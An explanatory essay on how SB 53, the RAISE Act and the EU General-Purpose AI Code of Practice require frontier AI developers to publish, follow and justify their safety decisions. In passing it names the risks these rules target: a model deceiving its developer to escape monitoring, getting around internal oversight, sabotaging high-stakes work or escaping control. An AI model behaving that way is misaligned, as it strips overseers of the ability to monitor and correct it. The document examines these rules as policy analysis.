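# Legal duties to document and justify AI developers' safety decisions

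## Why these laws ask for explanations instead of setting limits

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all leave the central safety decisions to the companies that build the most capable AI models. In return, they require each company to disclose how it makes those decisions, report its test results and, in some cases, give reasons that someone else can check later.

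Both state laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's term is "systemic risk", which covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A company sets out its own rules for assessing and reducing these risks in a safety framework, known as a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws and a "Safety and Security Framework" in the EU Code.

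### A score just under the threshold

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a finished model. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, in this case completing 60 percent of a set of planning tasks relevant to biological weapons. The model completes 54 percent. May the developer release it with its ordinary safeguards?

The example is invented, but the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers cases like it. The Code lists reasons why a measured score can mislead. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may find ways around the safeguards. A company that signs the Code must therefore leave a safety margin between its measured result and its limit. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the Code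 gives no figure. The model in the example would pass with a margin of five points and fail with a margin of ten.

A legislature that set the limit itself would also have to specify the test, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets, because each of these affects the score. It would have to decide how much credit to give for safeguards, and whether a model that the company runs on its own servers should face the same limit as one that anybody can download. These rules would all need revision as models changed. California's legislature expected even a much simpler number to become outdated. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update that definition.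 A limit that determined which models the public may have would need far more upkeep than this number, which only determines whom the law covers.

Legislators could also prohibit "unreasonable" risk and let a court decide later what that meant, as negligence law has always done. Someone other than the company would then have the last word, which is an advantage, but the developer with the 54 percent score still wouldn't know what to do before release. A regulator with the power to refuse the release would tell it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from US Senate negotiators that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. Legislators therefore have alternatives to asking for explanations, but they can't write the answer into the statute beforehand. The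 release is a discretionary safety decision, meaning that no outside rule settles it in advance, and it remains an open question who makes that decision and what that person owes to everyone else.

Scholars use the term management-based regulation for rules that require a firm to plan but let it choose the plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who gave the idea its standard analysis in 2003, contrasted it with rules that prescribe a particular technology (install this filter) and rules that prescribe a result (emit no more than this). Food safety regulators used management-based rules long before anyone applied them to AI. Such rules suit industries where firms differ considerably and the regulator cannot readily measure the outcome. Both conditions hold for frontier models, since the developer knows its model better than any agency does, and the outcome to avoid is a disaster too rare to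 track by counting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers should begin by making developers disclose what they do. The weakness of this approach is that a firm can write a lax plan and follow it fully. If the state will not judge the plan, some outsider needs a way to tell whether it is sound, and the firm's stated reasons are the most direct evidence available.

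### Four things a law can require

The word "transparency" loosely covers four duties in these texts. Applying them to the developer with the 54 percent score shows how they differ.

A law may require the developer to describe its procedure. SB 53, for example, requires a published framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters, including the review of test results and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy. A sentence explaining that a committee meets, looks at the scores and votes would count as such a description. Duties to report a result, such as the 54 percent, are similar because the reader learns what happened but not why.

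A law may also require the developer to follow its own procedure. Under SB 53, the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer commits in its framework to a test by outside experts and then skips it, it has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

A justification duty goes further by requiring the company to explain its decision, in this case why it thought six points were enough. The explanation would have to address how hard the testers tried, how much earlier models improved after their tests, and what the safeguards would catch.

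Finally, a law may require the developer to keep a record of its decision, including test logs, dates, drafts and the names of the people who made it. The record benefits the public only months after release, when an investigator wants to check whether the reasons the company gives are the ones it had at the time.

A developer can meet three of these duties and still not explain its decision. It can describe its committee, convene it, publish the 54 percent and archive the minutes without ever telling anyone why six points seemed enough. The duties also support each other. Reasons are hard to check without records, because a company can compose them afterwards. And if the procedure wasn't written down beforehand, the company can pick whichever test gives the answer it wanted and then sincerely justify that answer.

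### How each text reached its form

California first tried to set a limit. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where people would use them. Newsom then turned to a group of academics, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would remain free to make their own decisions, but others could check on them through disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

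SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In its findings, the legislature cites the report and notes that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore largely made an existing industry practice compulsory. It adopted the "verify" half of the slogan less fully, since a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk but does not have to hire any. The idea of a limit remains only in the findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the law imposes no duty of care.

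New York also dropped its limit, but only after the governor had signed it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed that year, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. The bill also required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate them. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban and the replication requirement and adopted most of California's text, often word for word. The December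 bill did not require an annual outside audit, although accounts of the amendment sometimes list one among the provisions dropped. It required only that developers review their own safety protocols once a year.

The amendment that removed the limit from RAISE also brought the word "justification" into New York's law. The 2025 version contained a prohibition and required good records, but it did not require developers to justify anything in writing. A company might still have prepared its reasons in case the attorney general sued and it had to defend its decision.

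The EU started from a general obligation. In a few lines, Article 55 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the general-purpose AI code over the following year, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the code as an adequate way for a provider to demonstrate compliance.

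Of the three texts, the Code comes closest to setting a limit. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. But the signatory makes that determination itself, using acceptance criteria it also sets, so a company with lenient criteria would face a lenient limit. This largely explains why the Code requires justifications. The state laws require a developer to describe its thresholds, while the Code also requires it to argue that using them keeps the risk acceptable.

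### Who is covered, and since when

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It must publish a basic transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, often as a "system card", the technical document that companies already issue with a release. Only a large frontier developer, one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must write and follow a framework. New York first based this threshold on a company's spending on computing. The amendment substituted California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

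Thresholds of this kind exclude some models. A model that reaches the same ability with less computing power is not a frontier model under either law, and a small company with a dangerous model is exempt from the framework duty. In its findings, California's legislature acknowledged the gap for smaller companies and suggested that further legislation might eventually be necessary. New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

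The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It has no revenue test, although the Code lets small and medium-sized companies report in less detail.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that Attorney General Letitia James had formed a team to enforce the RAISE Act and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers. A federal statute like the Senate draft could displace both state laws.

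In the EU, providers have had to meet the obligations for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act as adopted gives models that were already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring or medical devices. Those rules moved to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028. The obligations on the makers of the most capable models kept their dates. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's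 first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Article 55 binds every covered provider, whether or not it signs the voluntary Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signing offers a simpler route but no immunity, since under the Code's own text adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, bringing that chapter to 22 signatories. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so many of its signatories are too small to be affected by it. Meta declined to sign the Code in the summer of 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice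 confirmed, initial signatories released*), so the Code's justification duties do not bind it.

### Where each text demands a reason

The table sorts the three texts' requirements by kind. "Description" includes duties to report a result. The RAISE column follows the amended law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The numbers in the last column refer to the Code's measures.

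| Matter | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds or acceptance criteria | Description | Description, "in detail" | Description and justification (1.1, 4.1) |
| Points during development at which to run extra tests | No specific duty | No specific duty | Description and justification (1.1) |
| Forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier | No specific duty | No specific duty | Estimate with justification (1.1) |
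| Risks found in a particular model | Description, in a public summary | Description, in a public summary | Description and justification (7.3) |
| Decision to release a particular model | Description of the review process only | Description of the review process only | Detailed justification (7.2) |
| Treating a model as no riskier than an earlier one | No specific duty | No specific duty | Justification (7.3) |
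| Using no outside evaluator | Description of how far outsiders took part | Description of how far outsiders took part | Justification (7.4) |
| Replacing a listed security measure with another | Description of security practices | Description of security practices | Justification (7.3) |
| Changing the framework | Justification, for material changes | Justification, for material changes | Changelog of how and why, for every update (1.3) |
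| Redacting a published document | Justification, and a record for five years | Justification, and a record for five years | Removals allowed in public summaries, with no duty to justify them |
| Choice of methods, and key safety decisions | No specific duty | No specific duty | Record of key decisions; justification for the methods chosen (10.1) |

California and New York expressly require a "justification" in the same two cases: when a large developer makes a material change to its framework, and when a company redacts part of a document it must publish. Both states also require an incident report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but that explanation only supports the event's classification. The Code's ten commitments call for a justification on nine separate matters, including the model's release.

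In California, the developer with the 54 percent score must follow its framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment and the result. If it later raises its threshold from 60 to 70 percent, and the change is material, it must publish a justification within 30 days. It does not have to explain a decision that 54 is far enough below the current threshold of 60. The state laws thus require developers to give reasons for changing the rule or withholding text, but not for applying the rule, which involves most of the judgment.

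A good description of a company's safety practices contains some reasons, but it does not replace a justification for a specific decision. A framework that sets out how the company weighs its safeguards before deployment will partly show what it considers adequate. New York's version must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California's need only describe how it "approaches" them. But a framework covers decisions in general and usually predates the model in question, so it cannot explain why a particular model's score on a particular test was acceptable. The legislatures also knew how to ask for a justification, since the word "justification" appears twice within the same section of each law. New York could go further without new legislation, because the amended act lets its supervising office consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Cooley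 points out that California's agency has no similar rulemaking power.

The texts also differ in who can read the reasons. The two justifications that the states require are public. Under the Code, a signatory justifies a release in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, almost always without redactions. The public receives a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer that has signed the Code and also operates in California may therefore have written a full defence of its six-point margin for officials in Brussels, while Californians see the score and a description of the committee.

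## Publishing the method of decision in advance

The two state laws and the EU Code require a developer to write down how it will make safety decisions before it makes them. The developer sets out this method in its safety framework, which *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Section 22757.12(a) lists ten matters the framework must cover, and New York's amended RAISE Act repeats the list almost word for word. Several later duties depend on the framework. For example, a large developer that releases a model must summarize in its transparency report the risk assessments it carried out under the framework.

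### The ten matters and the decisions they govern

Four of the ten concern the release of a model. The developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds and checks whether a model has reached them, how it applies safeguards in response, how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards, and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy. The developer with the 54 percent score would describe the 60 percent threshold, the extra safeguards required above it, any outside laboratory that repeats the test, and the committee that considers the score.

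The list omits how much risk the developer is willing to accept and who has the authority to accept it. A fifth matter, "internal governance practices", comes close to covering the second point, but those practices only have to ensure that the company carries out its other processes. A developer could describe a compliance team and annual staff training without naming anyone who can stop a release. The EU Code covers both points by requiring signatories to set out their acceptance criteria and describe how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk.

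The developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering by outsiders and staff. The review that precedes a release also applies to a decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively", so a company could describe a month of use by its whole research staff as a trial. A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and it does not have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. The framework may therefore be the only public account of how the company manages risk during that period.

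An eighth matter is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The last two are how the framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and when the company will revise the framework. The provision on revision also requires the developer to describe how it determines that it has modified a model enough that it must publish a new transparency report. A company that counts only a new training run as a substantial modification will publish fewer reports than one that also counts each major round of fine-tuning. The statute does not set its own test for this, although a court could reject an absurd one.

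Most of this was familiar to the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in September 2023 and that twelve had done so by December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The new obligations were to cover all ten matters and to follow what the company had written.

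### Approaching, handling and justifying

A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each matter. A sentence such as "We set thresholds with the help of biosecurity experts and revise them as models improve" arguably does this without disclosing any thresholds. New York's law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the matter, which suggests it must describe its actual practice, such as which tests it runs, who runs them and what follows from a given score. A New York regulator could object that the example sentence lacks detail, while a California regulator would have to argue that it doesn't describe an approach at all. How much this difference matters will depend on how New York enforces its law after January 2027.

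Under either wording, the developer can leave out why its threshold is 60 percent and not 50, but the Code requires an explanation. Under Measure 4.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory may use another type of criterion only where tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must then justify how using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The developer in the example might present a trial in which people without biological training still failed at the critical steps when assisted by a model that scored in the high fifties. If that model had scored only 40, the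 developer would have to explain why the result should hold at 59.

Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to justify when it runs lighter tests during development. It can set these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. Suppose the developer tests a model each time its training compute has quadrupled, and its earlier models gained up to eight points with each quadrupling. A model that scored 54 at one test could then reach 62 before the next, crossing the threshold unnoticed. To justify this schedule, rather than just state the interval, the developer would have to either argue that the gap between tests was tolerable or test more often.

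The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. If the company's last three models came out six months apart and scored 30, 42 and 54, a straight line puts the next one at 66, past the threshold, in about six months. The company would need a reason to forecast two years instead, such as the remaining tasks being much harder than those its models have already mastered. The AI Office can later check the forecast against what happened, which it can do for few other parts of a framework.

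The signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Officials should therefore receive the argument for the threshold before the model's release. The Code also contains vague terms, such as the requirement that the trigger points, tiers and safety margin be "appropriate". Both companies and the AI Office can dispute what that term requires in the Code, whereas "as appropriate" in a company's own framework usually leaves the judgment to the company.

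### How a company's own words come to bind it

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large frontier developer to "comply with" the safety framework it publishes, so the state can now enforce rules that the company wrote for itself. Previously, a company that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gives this change too little weight. It scored SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety and accountability, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the statute "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The duty to comply goes beyond disclosure, though how far depends on how the company words its framework.

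Two hypothetical companies publish safety frameworks. The first writes: "We will test each model three times on our biological planning tasks. If it completes 60 percent or more in any run, we will not release it until outside experts have tested its safeguards for ten working days." The second writes: "If a model shows meaningful capability in biological planning, we will strengthen its safeguards and consult outside experts as appropriate." Each company's model then scores 63 percent, and each company releases its model after giving outside experts three days to test the safeguards.

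The table shows what a reviewer with full access to both companies' files could establish, first on these facts and then on three variations.

| What the reviewer finds | First company's clause | Second company's clause |
|---|---|---|
| The outside test lasted three days | Breach: seven days short | No breach if the company judged three days appropriate |
| No outside test took place | Breach | No breach if the company judged that none was appropriate |
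| Nobody considered whether to hold an outside test | Breach, because no test took place | Probably a breach, because "as appropriate" implies that somebody makes a judgment |
| The company ran its own tasks once instead of three times | Breach | No breach |

The two companies behaved identically, yet only the one that made the clearer promise broke the law. A reviewer can prove the first company's breach with a score and two dates, but to prove a breach by the second, the reviewer must show what people inside the company thought, or that they didn't think about the matter. A lawyer would recommend the second company's clause, especially since nobody drafting a framework can be sure that ten days will be available during a hurried release. The laws thus give every large developer a reason to promise less than it intends to do, or to promise it less exactly.

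The numerical clause is not always safer than the vague one. If the first company's model had scored 58 percent after a careless test, the company could have released it without outside review and still complied. It could also have made the tasks slightly harder to lower the score. The vague clause covers a model that scored low but alarmed the people who used it. A framework can combine the two by setting a number and requiring written reasons for any release close to it, much as the Code pairs measurable tiers with a safety margin that the company must justify.

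*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a developer could even state that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This probably goes too far. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a page declaring that the company has no such protocols is hard to fit within that definition. The definition still sets a very low minimum, which the second company's clause would easily meet. ARI also argues that a developer that had made a real commitment could drop it by publishing a new version of its framework. That is largely right, although the developer would have to publish a justification if the change was material.

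### The frameworks in force in 2026

The leading companies' published frameworks contain both kinds of clause, but far more of the second. The table shows how five of them state their thresholds and who makes the decision. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had outside experts grade nine companies, and the last column gives their grade for each company's safety framework.

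| Company | How it states its thresholds | Who decides | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, mostly in words, with numbers for automated research | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 version | B- |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability, mostly in words | Company leadership, which can override its Safety Advisory Group | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels in words, matched to an outside scale of security levels | No clear authority | C |
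| Meta | Detailed threat scenarios, but undisclosed thresholds | Not the board, which has no power over deployment | C- |
| xAI | Some thresholds, with no procedure linking them to deployment | No defined authority | D |

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains some of the most specific language. Its first threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold doesn't name a test or a passing score. The second, which covers new kinds of weapon, is somewhat more exact. It depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The third covers misaligned AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes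 work.

Anthropic attaches numbers to the fourth threshold, on automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The policy illustrates the second test with a normal year that brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for an effective increase of nine times. At double speed, one year brings two years' progress, an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times. To check whether a model had met this test, an outsider would need Anthropic's estimate of the normal rate, its measurements of current progress and its view of what caused the change.

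Anthropic defends the general wording of the other thresholds by arguing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its policy therefore calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, not a particular score. Tests do become outdated, and a developer tied to an old one might measure the wrong thing. But Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. In its policy, Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

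OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. At least one of the thresholds includes a number. For self-improving AI, OpenAI asks whether a model could bring about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

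A threshold stated in words can still change what a company does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the previous night, based on expert assessments and internal test results from the preceding days. Though uncertain, OpenAI took the cautious view and told the public, which a company intent on exploiting vague wording would not have done. But the conclusion depended on OpenAI's own judgment. If the company had decided that it could rule out the capability, a reader with only the framework could not have shown that it was wrong.

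Numerical standards are even rarer for safeguards than for capabilities. None of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025 set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, or stated the greatest acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. Even a developer with a firm 60 percent threshold would therefore have no agreed way to measure whether its safeguards were good enough once it reached that threshold.

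When a framework is vague about who decides, the decision is also harder to investigate. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Version 3.0 of the company's framework, from 2025, referred to an "appropriate governance function" where the previous version had named three councils. An investigator can ask for the minutes of a named council's meeting, but if the framework mentions only an appropriate function, the company can point to almost any meeting as the one where the decision was made.

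### Legal documents beside voluntary ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents. OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with a Frontier Governance Framework that covers SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

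The companies have a practical reason to do this, because their definitions of disaster differ from the statutory one. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's severe harms begin with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet neither definition but would far exceed California's threshold of 50. A company that relied only on its voluntary framework could miss risks that the law covers.

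The separation also affects what the state can enforce. If the duty to comply applies only to the legal document, a company can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one and break them without violating that duty. This might not work, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, and a published policy for managing catastrophic AI risk arguably meets the definition whatever the company calls it. California's attorney general could make that argument, but would have to persuade a court to disregard the company's labels.

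Companies that signed the Code, however, have a reason to publish more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for the Code's four specified risks, a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and an allocation of responsibility. OpenAI needs these sections for the EU. Because it uses the same document in California, that state's attorney general may be able to enforce commitments that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to make. Meta did not sign the Code, so it has less reason to publish anything comparable.

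### Whether criticism makes frameworks more precise

Supporters of these laws can answer that vague clauses are at least public. Anyone can compare "as appropriate" with a rival's ten-day test and ask why the company would not commit itself. If customers, journalists, investors and legislators think less of companies that write this way, their criticism could push those companies to be specific where the statute does not. This works only if outsiders can recognize a vague framework and compare it with others, and if the company cares what they conclude.

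The *AI Safety Index* shows that outsiders can recognize a published method of decision. It grades safety frameworks on four criteria: how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, how it reduces risks, and who oversees the process. The indicators came from SaferAI, a research nonprofit. Seven experts shared the grading across the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and an absolute scale rather than comparing companies with each other. They found that companies rarely stated quantitative thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders could override their own advisers, and that xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding. Outsiders could not have reached these conclusions if the companies had kept their frameworks private.

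Comparison is harder because each expert decided how much weight to give each criterion, and the index reports only the average. The panel also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, so a grade may reflect how carefully a company drafted its reports or how much it disclosed. At the bottom of the scale, grades depend little on whether a company published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework and received a D-, with some credit for their safety teams and for commitments they had signed, while xAI published one and received a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, also without published frameworks, failed. If publishing a weak framework raises a company's grade so little, a low grade gives the company little reason to improve the framework.

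The evidence on whether companies respond to criticism is mixed. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks but found the frameworks limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. By July 2026, Meta had published a more detailed framework and risen from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, had not returned the institute's survey. All five companies in the table had updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and the new versions were fuller, but the institute described the shortage of quantitative thresholds as a weakness that persisted from earlier editions. Criticism and legal deadlines together seem to have produced longer frameworks more reliably than checkable ones, although two editions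 seven months apart are not enough to separate their effects.

Competition may explain part of this. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, in some cases making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Such a conditional pledge is hard to enforce even when it is worded exactly, because a reviewer must first establish how other companies behaved. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article that compares companies' conduct with their frameworks, argues that even a company founded out of concern for safety comes under pressure to maximize profit, because it needs money to stay at the frontier. Investors who dislike delay may prefer the vague clauses that safety researchers criticize.

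Outside critics also depend on what companies publish. The Code's signatories must fully justify their thresholds to the AI Office but not to the public, and the state laws require no such justification. A critic can therefore see that a California framework is vague but can't tell whether the company has a good reason, such as uncertainty about which test to use, or is just protecting itself.

California has not yet decided how much detail to expect in frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the choices that the state must make early in implementing SB 53. California's agency lacks New York's rulemaking power, so it would have to make that choice mostly through guidance and the cases it refers for enforcement. Companies may learn more about the meaning of "describes" from the first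 framework that the attorney general challenges, or declines to challenge, than from the statute.

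## Giving reasons for releasing a model

Developers write a framework for all their models and then have to apply it to each one. Before releasing a model, the developer must decide whether the model's remaining risk is low enough. The three texts differ most in what the developer must write down about that decision. The developer does this in a transparency report in the two states and in a Model Report under the EU Code.

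### The states' transparency report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the day it deploys the model. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfill the framework.

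The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats both lists, and Morrison Foerster describes the two states' reports as identical. A developer can give a model to outside testers before publishing anything, because neither state counts a model as deployed when a third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

None of these eleven items is the developer's reason for accepting the remaining risk, though two come close. The developer must summarize an assessment's results, including any finding such as "the overall risk is low", but it need not argue for that finding. The "other steps" include anything else the framework calls for, so a developer whose framework promises a written decision with reasons before each release would have to mention that decision in its report. Careful companies can bind themselves this way, although a lawyer would probably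 advise against the promise, as with the ten-day outside test.

### From a test result to a decision under the Code

A signatory of the Code first identifies the model's systemic risks and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm. It then gathers evidence, including tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues allow estimates in numbers or words, so one company might put the chance of a serious biological attack at 0.1 percent a year while another calls it "unlikely".

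Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to compare these estimates, and the model's capabilities, with the acceptance criteria in its framework after allowing for a safety margin. It must do this for each risk and for the overall risk, which can be too high even when each individual risk is acceptable. Suppose a company accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 0.2 percent from any one risk and 0.5 percent overall. A model with four separate risks of 0.15 percent each would meet the limit for each risk but exceed the overall limit, because together they come to about 0.6 percent.

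When setting the margin, the signatory must consider factors including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose last three models all proved more capable than its tests indicated therefore needs to set a wider margin than one whose tests have been more accurate.

Measure 4.2 lets a signatory develop a model, use it internally or release it only if the risks are acceptable. It also covers risks that are acceptable today but that the signatory can reasonably foresee will soon become unacceptable. A signatory that has to add safeguards must then repeat the whole assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

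CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define these criteria beforehand, because this stops them from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. Under the Code, however, a signatory can still update its framework at any time, even after seeing a model's scores, as long as it records how and why it made the change.

### What the Model Report must contain

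Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the details of its safety margins. The signatory must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Finally, it must describe how it made the decision, including whether governments or other outsiders had any influence and how independent evaluators' findings informed the decision.

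The list of conditions is the most unusual of these. A company can nearly always find an argument for releasing a model, but to state what would prove that argument wrong, it has to identify the assumptions the argument depends on. The company must also update the report if one of the conditions comes true.

Measure 7.3 also requires the signatory to provide every test result that helps in understanding the risks. The signatory must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, so that a reader can see how much safety depends on the safeguards. It must also state the safeguards' limitations and its assumptions about how people will use the model.

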